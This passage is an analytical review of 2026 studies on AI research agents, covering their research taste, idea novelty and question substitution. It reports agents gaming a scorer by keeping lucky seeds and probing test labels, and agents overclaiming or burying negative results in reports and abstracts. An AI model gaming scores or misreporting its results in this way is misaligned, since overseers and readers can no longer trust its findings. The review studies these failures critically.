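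A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If each doubling of GPU time adds 0.15 to the score, a model with final score *s* has a compute multiplier of 2^((*s*−1)/0.15). This gives 0.25 for a score of 0.70 and 0.07 for a score of 0.43, close to the measured values for GPT-5.2 and o3. If final scores keep doubling every 14.6 months, the compute multiplier doubles about every 14 months when scores are near GPT-4's level and about every 3 months when they are near the expert's.

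So steady progress in final scores might be enough to produce the acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn found a statistically clear break in the compute trend at the release of GPT-5.2. But their test compared two straight trend lines with one, and a trend that curves smoothly upward could also fit a single line poorly.

The compute multiplier is still a valid measure, since a researcher who needs half as much GPU time is very valuable to a lab that is short of it. But the final scores better show whether models find solutions far beyond the experts', and the models' lead there is still small.

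### What the models did and didn't need to do

To see whether the models had won with new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' submissions. The four categories were tuning a known recipe, combining published components, modifying a published component, and inventing something not in the literature. None of the 540 was an invention, and neither was any human submission. Of the human submissions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined components and 8% modified one. The tasks evidently reward skilled use of known methods, so they can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing new ones.

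Models are also fairly good at predicting results, which reduces the number of experiments they need to run. In a separate test, they predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Their error was about halfway between the error from simply guessing that each score would equal the last one and the unavoidable error from random variation.

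Agents are weaker at deciding when a result is more than noise. Fable 5.1, for example, skipped seed checks. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. It rarely stopped an experiment partway, and when it did, it was mostly because of bugs. Fable 5.1 canceled fewer than one experiment per run, while the experts in the baseline canceled about five.

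In the test most relevant to open-ended research, Jaffe and Sherburn gave the Researcher four tasks, told it that a hidden score existed but not how it was computed, and withheld the validation data. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the lower figures also understate how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

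Both models usually built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data for testing, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described an Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, a real problem from alignment research. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one, a small-scale version of people having to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents wrote their own code, exchanged it with each other, and shared results on a forum.

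The score was the performance gap recovered:

(trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

In a hypothetical example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would reach 80%, a student that reaches 75% using only the teacher's labels has recovered 0.75 of the gap. In the study, the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses people would prefer.

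In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. However, the agents started with the code for the human baselines, and the paper plots their progress from the human result.

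The 0.97 may also overstate the method's quality. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them practice on the test data. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend testing the agents' ideas on new datasets.

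The team's own transfer tests gave mixed results. The best method also worked on math and coding tasks, while another worked on math but not coding. The team then tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The team had tried only one simple way of asking the base model to compare answers, and suspects that this drew out too little information. Still, nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

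A group of nine agents that received different, loosely worded research directions improved faster and ended with a higher score than a group of nine with no assigned directions. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions.

More detailed instructions didn't help in the team's development runs. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the agents committed compute to them that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

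Wen and colleagues suggest that diversity could replace taste on problems like this. The idea has some merit, since a team that can try nine directions and score them all doesn't need to know in advance which is best. But the score has to be trustworthy, and each trial has to take little time and compute. The Personas and TabPFN agents had no such score to rely on.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

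A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered more problems and involved more people. The agents had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each of their methods could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a separate program then scored the trained model.

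The program scored each method on three to five public benchmarks. It measured the fraction of the possible improvement the method achieved on each one, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that achieves half the possible improvement on two benchmarks but none on a third gets zero, so an agent can't score well by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, its best dataset had brought the model's score on an automated behavior audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored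 72%. The 65% score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, though Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, which the team then implemented. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

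Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing the result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it probably includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while passing a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A second attempt might have fixed some of those. The team also says its participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

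In a fairer test, the team gave the human ideas to agents and let them iterate. It compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents had to implement the human idea faithfully and try to improve it, but could drop it if another approach clearly worked better. Both sets of runs performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either.

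This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because every run began with a survey of published research, so all the agents were already working from human ideas. The experts may have had little to add. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied mainly on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it.

The survey might also explain why directions mattered in April but not in August. The August agents also converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, but scores kept rising. If agents can already find a good approach in the literature, they have less to gain from trying different ones. When the team removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the improvement dropped from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible gain. This explanation is only a guess, because that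 was a single run and the two studies used different models and problems.

The check on general abilities shows how much the results depend on the people who write the score. Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if it lowered a benchmark score by clearly more than the noise, and with their sample sizes, a drop of 10 points could pass. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures, and on five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the check, but a stricter one might well have selected different methods.

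### Execution and direction

*LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. These studies give good evidence that agents have tactical taste, in addition to the engineering skill that the shadow evaluations had already shown. The agents chose hypotheses, designed experiments and used the results to decide what to do next, often as well as experienced people do.

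People made the strategic choices before the agents started. They decided that sycophancy was worth fixing, what counted as sycophancy, and what loss of general ability was acceptable. This takes work, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that they spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each TasteVal task.

An agent may also fail to notice that its score is a poor measure. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a research agent kept raising its main metric while other things that mattered got worse. The researchers gave it more metrics and explained why each was important, which helped somewhat, but the agent never questioned the main metric itself. The project's best result followed a change to the model's inputs that a person had initiated. Letting agents rewrite their own metric might not solve this, since they could make the task easier instead of better.

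In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, written in March before the shadow evaluations came out, Africa (2026) argues that this is now the main bottleneck in alignment research. In his view, AI automates a task sooner when the task is well specified, its output is easy to check, feedback is fast, training data is plentiful and the work combines few fields. Running a specified experiment meets most of these conditions. Formalization, or turning a vague concern into a precise question, meets few of them, and deciding which research directions matter meets even fewer.

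Good direction therefore becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. Africa wants the field to stop funding people mainly to implement ideas and instead invest in senior researchers who choose ideas well. He thinks AI can help with formalization by suggesting many versions of a question, perhaps giving a twofold improvement. But he doesn't expect it to replace human judgment about which version is right before about September 2027.

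One of Africa's examples is deciding what a persona is. It might be a hidden factor behind a model's behavior, a cluster in its internal activations, or a state the model tends to return to. The Personas agent faced much the same question and handled it badly. This fits Africa's argument well, but he also graded the agent's paper, so it isn't independent support.

Wen and colleagues agree with him about where the difficulty is moving, concluding that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimize. They are more optimistic about what agents can do in the meantime, but their success depended on having such an evaluation.

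The finding that human starting ideas didn't help is evidence against a broad version of Africa's claim, in which expert direction is valuable at every level. But the experts were suggesting how to reach a target that someone had already defined. Africa classes that as open-ended technical work within a field, where he expects AI to progress faster than on formalization.

TasteVal's hidden-score test is a more serious challenge. Opus 5 was about half as efficient without the score. If the recent trend continues, models would make up a loss of that size in about three months. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no sign that progress is slower when the score is hidden, though they tested only two models. Still, the test had a correct score and the task description gave the models a basis for guessing it, whereas a researcher trying to define deceptive alignment has no hidden answer to approximate.

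Forecasts depend heavily on whether strategic taste will improve as fast as tactical taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, the chance that improvements in taste alone would make AI research accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the abilities TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as those it does. If Africa is right, the unmeasured abilities will improve more slowly.

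Africa admits there is little quantitative evidence about formalization. He also says his forecast could fail suddenly, for example if someone found a quick way to test whether a formalization captures the right concern, or if reasoning skills learned in one field began to carry over to others.

A later benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests a related ability by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. The standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was probably better than chance but clearly below the researchers' 77%. The researchers' preferences could also be wrong, since nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which ones worked.

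## What do agents choose to study when the choice is theirs?

When agents choose their own research, they mostly propose sensible next steps from existing work. The most direct evidence is rTaste, in which Kanke had six recent models read new papers and design 415 follow-up experiments. Model auditors judged 194 of these sound, valuable and new, but only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. The next step is sometimes what a field most needs, so favoring it isn't necessarily bad judgment. Kanke also didn't give human researchers the same task, so we don't know whether they would choose differently.

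### Easy, incremental and obvious questions

The streetlight effect is the habit of studying what is easy to study instead of what matters for the question. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. An example is the agent in the arithmetic project described earlier that measured the accuracy drop on twelve public models instead of looking for its cause.

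Easy, incremental and obvious research are different things, though people often treat them as the same. An easy experiment needs few resources and will probably give a clean result. An incremental one changes little about earlier work, and an obvious one would occur to most people in the field. Repeating a study with a model ten times the size is incremental but expensive. Testing whether an irrelevant sentence *without* a number does any harm is easy and fairly obvious, but it would give the arithmetic team the result they most need.

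To prove a streetlight effect, a study would have to show that an agent passed over something more important because it was harder. A list of obvious or incremental proposals doesn't show that. The available studies measure other things, such as how obvious the proposals are, how far they move from earlier work, and whether researchers went on to do the same work.

### What agents propose after reading a paper

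Kanke used seven papers on natural language processing, all with public code. They came out in August and September 2026, so an agent had little follow-up work to copy. The agent's instructions were to use a paper as inspiration and choose its own question. After searching the literature, it proposed five small experiments, each with a hypothesis, a method and a numerical threshold. It then estimated the chance that each result would pass its threshold, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were.

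For each paper, each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a lead. One of the 84 runs produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests. The other 83 produced five experiments each.

A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, using one GPU for at most 45 minutes and models of up to 8 billion parameters. All but three experiments produced a result. Three models audited the results without knowing who had proposed each experiment. An experiment counted as sound if it followed its plan and produced valid evidence, and as valuable if its median rating was at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. It counted as new if neither of two other model judges found closely related earlier work. Since the papers were only weeks old, "new" mostly means that nobody had published the experiment yet.

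Kanke measured obviousness in two ways. Each of the six models listed ten follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched an idea on one of these lists. Three reviewing models also estimated how many of ten researchers in the area would think of each idea. By the reviewers' ratings, 73 of the 194 good experiments were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. The two measures sometimes disagree, since a fifth of all the experiments that the reviewers rated as non-obvious and beyond the paper also appeared on a list.

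Of the completed experiments, 66% built on the paper's method, data or results, and 24% checked one of its claims. The agents also tended to have the same ideas. One paper described a faster way for certain language models to generate text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. In all eight runs of the four larger models, the agent wrote down the same check of that argument as its first experiment. That check may well be the best thing to do with such a paper, but a lab that ran all eight agents would learn little from the seven repeats.

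The four larger models differed much more in how obvious their ideas were than in how many good experiments they proposed, while the two smaller models proposed far fewer good ones:

| Model | Experiments | Sound, valuable and new | On a list of obvious follow-ups | Non-obvious and beyond the paper | Passed their threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 16 | 42 | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 19 | 42 | 30% |
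| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 38 | 10 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 37 | 7 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 38 | 13 | 29% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 33 | 12 | 38% |

On the same papers, the share of non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper was 48 percentage points higher for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol than for the two Claude models (95% interval 29 to 66). GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the three reviewers, which could have inflated this gap, but the other two reviewers also put these two models ahead.

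The reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' more obvious experiments than for the less obvious ones from Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so non-obvious ideas weren't clearly more promising. The Claude models' experiments also took more than twice as much GPU time to implement.

The smaller models, Luna and Muse Spark, instead often ran sound experiments that gave no evidence about the hypothesis. Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 38% of its sound experiments gave such evidence, compared with 74% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Working as a team might help a little. Teams produced 0.71 more good experiments out of five than single agents, but the 95% interval (−0.10 to 1.52) includes zero, and their ideas were about as obvious as those of single agents.

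### Can agents tell which of their experiments are best?

The experiment the agent ranked highest was also the auditors' favorite in 38% of runs, while a random pick would be the favorite in 20%. But the highest-ranked experiment was the favorite only 3 percentage points more often than the one the agent had written first (95% interval −8 to 15). The study therefore shows no gain from the ranking, although it is too small to rule out a moderate one.

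In 47% of runs, the agent's first choice was the experiment it had written first. Agents tend to write their obvious ideas first. The first experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of runs, compared with 35% for the fifth. The preference for first-written experiments seems to be more than a bias toward the first item on a list, because the auditors saw the five experiments in random order and still preferred the first-written one in roughly 35% of runs. The models seem to share a preference for the ideas that come to them first.

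Agents also tended to favor experiments that would succeed. The first choice passed its threshold in 47% of runs and the last choice in 29%, yet the first choice was sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick. This is the closest rTaste comes to showing a streetlight effect. But an experiment that is likely to succeed may still be important, and the agents knew that all five experiments would run, so the ranking had no consequences. An agent that could run only one might choose more carefully.

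Kanke scored the agents' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the result passed its threshold and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the result passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if the result fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The agents' average score was 0.192, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A baseline that predicted the pass rate from the other six papers for every experiment scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict how their experiments would turn out.

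However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five written plans forecast the results about as well as the agent did. The agent scored 0.006 better, with a 95% interval from 0.009 worse to 0.021 better. The agent had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code, but neither measurably improved its forecasts. One possible reason is that each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, and so gave the fresh copy everything relevant.

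Comparing the models' Brier scores directly would be misleading because their experiments passed at different rates. Always forecasting the true pass rate *r* gives a score of *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.16 for Astra's experiments and about 0.25 for Fable 5.1's. Astra scored 0.120 and Fable 5.1 scored 0.222, so both beat that baseline. Luna scored 0.251 and would have done better, at about 0.21, by forecasting its pass rate of 29% for every experiment. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident on average, and the other four models were overconfident.

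A low pass rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model takes more risks. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, while the other models mostly required only the estimate to pass, so a finding that meets the other models' criterion can fail this stricter one.

### How far ideas move from their starting papers

Seven papers in one field are a narrow sample. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analyzed 219,655 ideas from 155 research areas in 12 fields, including medicine, physics and sociology. They gave each agent five related papers and asked for a new research idea. They combined five models with five setups, ranging from a single prompt to a tournament in which agents rank competing ideas. In every setup except the single prompt, the agent could also search for other papers available at the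 time.

To compare ideas, Tang and Yang turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between these lists. They compared the AI ideas with human papers on four measures:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from other ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
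| Share of the field's most common keywords next year | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The AI ideas were more alike, stayed closer to their starting papers and anticipated less of what the field did next. An idea that exists only in a dataset has no citations, so its citation score is the average for the 20 most similar human papers. This is a weak proxy, since its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155 when Tang and Yang tested it on human papers.

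The gap in distance from the starting papers is hard to interpret, because some of it would exist even if agents and people had the same taste. The human papers in this comparison were later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers. A paper may cite another just for a dataset or a statistical method and study something quite different. The agent had to develop an idea from all five.

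A better sign of incremental thinking is that only 10.5% of the AI ideas posed a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. On this measure, though, Tang and Yang compared the AI ideas only with the starting papers, so we don't know how many human follow-up papers would count as asking a new question.

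The models were also fairly weak by late-2026 standards. Four were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's ideas resembled papers that were cited about as often as the human follow-up work, but its ideas were the least varied of any model's. GPT-5.4 is only one stronger model, and rTaste shows that models from the same period can differ a great deal.

### Shared directions, different approaches

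An idea can stay close to earlier work and still be what the field does next. To see how often this happens, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, then compared the proposals with papers released in 2026 (*IdeaTaste*). The areas were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total, and each agent had up to 20 steps to search, plan and write.

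A language model summarized each proposal and paper by its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged which of these parts agreed, and rare kinds of agreement counted for more. Even among the 2026 papers, close matches were rare, with scores between 10.5% and 13.9% depending on the area. The agents reached 18% of this human level on average, and 26% on a similar comparison of cited literature.

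One example concerns models that contain many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. Fetching experts from storage is slow on a device with little memory, so a 2026 paper by human researchers retrained the router to reuse recently chosen experts. One proposal by Qwen3.8-27B had the same problem and motivation but a different solution. It left the model unchanged and tried to predict from the prompt's topic which experts would be needed. Another of Qwen's proposals did retrain the router.

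Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find a field's directions but rarely reach its concrete approaches. Their main evidence comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research, where they labeled the tasks and methods in every proposal and paper. In one setup, each agent received a topic and could read other agents' earlier proposals. Together, the agents covered tasks accounting for about 95% of the task labels in human papers and methods accounting for 91% of the method labels. But they covered only half of the combinations of task and method.

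That setup doesn't show what agents choose freely, because the scaffold assigned the topics. In another setup, Zhong and colleagues told each DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent only that it was a researcher in the area, and the agents' directions were narrow there too. They missed half of the human task labels, and their ten most common tasks made up 94% of their own labels, compared with 44% for the human papers. Building benchmarks accounted for 27% of their method labels, compared with 7% of those in human papers.

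Zhong and colleagues didn't test why the agents preferred benchmarks. One possible explanation is a streetlight effect, in which agents may choose benchmarks because building one reliably produces something to report. The preference isn't universal, since Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a new method at least 99% of the time in every area.

The gap in approaches is also smaller than it first appears, because approaches are more specific than problems and people rarely share an approach either. In the field of machine learning systems, Llama 4 Scout with assigned topics matched 10% of the human papers on problem and 0.9% on approach. When human papers were compared with each other, the figures were 28.3% and 4.0%. Llama reached about a third of the human rate on problems and a fifth on approaches.

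An agent can match what people do without having good ideas, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. They had 11 experienced reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human papers averaged 49.5 overall and the proposals 38.5. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and scored 46.9, close to the human papers.

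The reviewers doubted that the proposals with no human counterpart were good directions people had overlooked. They gave these proposals an average of 46.6 for expected success, compared with 72.4 for human papers that no proposal matched. But the reviewers read the abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract often states that the method worked, while a proposal can only contain a prediction. The reviewers also labeled the proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time, which may have affected their ratings.

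### Why agents might stay close to existing work

One possible cause is that language models learn from published research and imitate it. Imitation may well explain why agents keep the questions they find in papers, but it explains their methods less well. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals overlapped with the earlier literature by 4% to 6%, compared with 10% for the 2026 human papers. The agents seem to take a familiar question and pair it with a method that researchers didn't choose before or afterward. Training on published work also can't fully explain the rTaste results. All six models had presumably been trained on such work, but 60% of Astra's experiments were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, compared with 10% of Fable 5.1's.

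The prompts may have encouraged caution. In some of Tang and Yang's setups the prompts called for feasible ideas, but in all of them they also called for novel ones. In the Agent Laboratory setup, agents were told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Their ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, almost as far as the human follow-up work, but were also the most similar to one another. This suggests that a prompt can push an agent away from its sources without making its ideas more varied, though the setups differed in other ways too, so the prompt may not be the cause. In rTaste, Kanke told the agents that an experiment is useful only if its outcome isn't obvious in advance. He also told them to start from a paper, so it is not very surprising that two thirds of the experiments built on that paper.

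Small budgets could also rule out ambitious work. In rTaste, 45 minutes on one GPU was too little for many new directions. But the median experiment took only 12 minutes to implement, and because all the models had the same limits, the budget can't explain the differences between them. Tang and Yang's agents and those in IdeaTaste wrote ideas that nobody had to carry out, yet these were still less varied than human papers. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations had far larger budgets and still settled on an approach too soon. A larger budget may be necessary for ambitious research, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

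The judges' preferences affect the ranking results most. Kanke's auditors gave higher ranks to obvious follow-ups and to sound experiments that passed their threshold, mostly because passing results gave clearer evidence. The agents' first choices also tended to be experiments likely to succeed. Some of the agreement between agents and auditors may therefore reflect a shared preference for clear positive results rather than good judgment about what is worth knowing. The auditors' preference can't explain why the agents proposed obvious experiments, unless the agents' training rewarded the same preference, which none of these studies tested.

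Models produced all the labels in rTaste, and the TASTE benchmark suggests that models are not yet reliable judges of research ideas. Kanke's two novelty judges also often disagreed. Opus 5.5 found no close earlier work for 387 of the 415 experiments, while GPT-6.1 Sol found none for 298. Other judges could easily have changed the count of 194 good experiments.

### Would people choose differently?

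Human research is often incremental too. Of the 2026 human papers on automated research, 19% addressed a problem that the judge also found in an earlier paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals did so less often. Some of the human overlap comes from groups continuing their own work, which is normal and often sensible.

Published papers are also a demanding standard for an agent's ideas. Researchers usually drop many ideas before they publish one, and they can change an idea when the first experiments fail. The agents' proposals had not been tested in experiments. A fairer comparison would use the ideas that people write down before they start. Kanke cites blind comparisons of this kind, in which experts rated model ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried the ideas out, the advantage disappeared. Those results suggest that models don't lack novelty in their written ideas,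 though the comparison didn't use the newest models.

Hundreds of proposals in IdeaTaste came from one model with much the same instructions, whereas a research community contains thousands of people with different training, equipment and interests. One person writing 300 proposals would probably repeat themselves too. Using several models still produced less variety than human papers, at least with the models that Tang and Yang tested. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, compared with 0.599 for human papers. If a field relied heavily on a few models, this lack of variety would be a problem even if every proposal were reasonable.

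rTaste has no human baseline. We don't know how many of a researcher's first five ideas after reading one of the papers would be obvious, or whether the researcher would rank them any better than the agents ranked theirs. Kanke proposes giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget, letting them choose which of their own experiments to fund, and allowing them to revise their choices after the first results. If agents funded experiments that were likely to succeed while people funded harder and more important ones, that would be much better evidence of a streetlight effect than any current study provides.

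## Do agents answer the question they were asked?

Agents often replace the question they were asked with a narrower or different one that is easier to answer, then present the result as if it settled the original. This question substitution can happen even when a person has chosen a good question, so careful human direction doesn't prevent it.

### Substitution and open narrowing

In the arithmetic project, the team asked why an irrelevant sentence lowers a model's accuracy and whether the agent could fix it. An agent could drift from that question in several ways:

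- **A smaller dataset.** It tests 40 problems where the question needs 1,000.
- **An easier metric.** It counts how often the model mentions the irrelevant number, not how often the answer is right.
- **A dropped control.** It adds sentences with numbers but never adds equally long sentences without them, so it can't separate the effect of numbers from the effect of length.
- **A changed hypothesis.** "Irrelevant numbers cause the drop" becomes "extra sentences change the model's answers", which is almost certain to be true.
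- **A claim wider than the test.** It tests one model and writes about language models in general.

Good researchers narrow their questions in many of the same ways. With 100 GPU-hours, testing a single model may be the right decision. Researchers are open about the narrowing if they say what they left out and why, and limit their conclusions to what they tested. The TabPFN agent was fairly open about changing its aim when it switched to a negative-results paper, but its claims still went beyond its experiments.

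### From a question to a misleading abstract

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a careful agent ended up with a misleading abstract. The question was whether a light, interpretable model could beat a deep network at forecasting a building's heating and cooling load on small devices. The agent downloaded a real energy dataset and split it by time so that no future data leaked into training. It then compared an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with two generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate effect for each input, making them easy to inspect.

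The smaller GAM's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's, but the LSTM had barely learned anything. Its R², the share of the variation in load that its forecasts explained, was 0.076, while the agent noted that values above 0.6 are typical. So the agent had tested whether a GAM can beat a network that failed to train, which was not the question it was asked.

The difference could easily reverse the answer. A model's root-mean-square error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average, is √(1 − R²):

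- for the LSTM in the run, √(1 − 0.076) ≈ 0.96;
- for the GAM, if the 22.4% refers to this kind of error, 0.776 × 0.96 ≈ 0.75;
- for an LSTM with an R² of 0.6, √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 0.63.

On these figures, an ordinary LSTM would have beaten the GAM by about 15%.

The abstract still opened with the 22.4% improvement, although the agent wrote in the review section at the end of the paper that the baseline was almost certainly broken and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added a simple baseline that repeats the last observed value, but it did neither. Admitting the problem in the review section hardly discloses the narrowing, because someone who reads only the abstract will come away with a claim that the agent had itself called uninterpretable.

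### How often it happens

Fei and colleagues built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task described what researchers in the field believed and what remained unresolved, but left out the paper's findings. Seventy tasks were open-ended and 30 had a score. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, with about four hours per task, for a total of 800 runs.

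Experts read complete trajectories, noted every failure they saw, and grouped the failures into patterns until further reading turned up no new ones, which left them with 45. An agent running Claude Opus 5 then examined the code, data, logs and report from each run and wrote an analysis that had to cite evidence for every problem. In a second pass, a labeling judge assigned each problem to one of the patterns or to none.

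| Pattern | What it means | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming with concealed negative results | The report exaggerates findings or hides failures | 78.1% |
| Implementation discrepancy | The code does something other than the stated method | 72.1% |
| Circular validation | The agent tests a model on its own synthetic data or relies on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Metric misalignment | The metric doesn't reflect the research objective | 68.1% |
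| Hypothesis-experiment mismatch | The experiment doesn't test the hypothesis | 52.5% |
| Goal drift | The agent strays gradually from its original aim | 7.8% |

These percentages are shares of runs, not of tasks or of all failures. The judge found metric misalignment in 545 of the 800 runs (68.1%). A run can count toward several rows, and the average run showed about 16 of the 45 patterns.

One agent was asked how well real private buyers and cooperatives include small farmers. It answered by simulating 400 farmers over 12 seasons. It set the reliability of payments at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, with a similar gap in contract stability. The cooperatives came out ahead, but the agent admitted in its review that this result followed from its own assumptions.

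Agents rarely drifted from the question partway through a project. When their answer didn't match the question, they had usually chosen the wrong metric or test in the plan, so a person who read the plan carefully could catch some of these errors before the agent used any compute.

The high rates should be discounted somewhat. The judge was told to find 25 to 40 problems per run, and a program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28. A judge with that quota will find faults in good research too. Human experts labeled 50 of the runs, and the judge had 85% precision and 81% recall against their labels, which means the experts marked slightly more failures than it did. This is reassuring, but the experts used the same rubric and had refined the categories on those same 50 runs. Fei and colleagues also don't report agreement for individual patterns, so the error on any one row is unknown.

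In the example of metric misalignment that Fei and colleagues give, an agent measured how the adoption of digital tools differs between small British firms of different sizes. The judge faulted it because the original paper measured prediction error, but the task had withheld that metric. Unless the background text hinted at the metric, the agent guessed it wrong rather than abandoning a question it had been given. The 68.1% therefore probably overstates how often agents replaced a metric they knew they were supposed to use.

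The top row also covers more than its name suggests. One agent trained two image detectors that scored 0.015 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and announced a 9.8-fold improvement. It disclosed both scores, but it compared two failing detectors instead of answering whether the method works.

Claude Opus 4.8 overclaimed in 86 of its 100 runs, although its papers hedged too much in the shadow evaluations. It may have overclaimed in the 100 runs because the agents there reviewed their own reports only once, at the end, and had no outside critics.

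### Dropped controls and small samples

In a rediscovery task, an agent gets a published paper's question without its findings and is scored on how many of those findings it recovers. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has 30 such tasks, built from studies of how language models behave. Each agent also received the datasets and the evaluation criterion, so it had less room to misread the question than agents had in Fei and colleagues' tasks.

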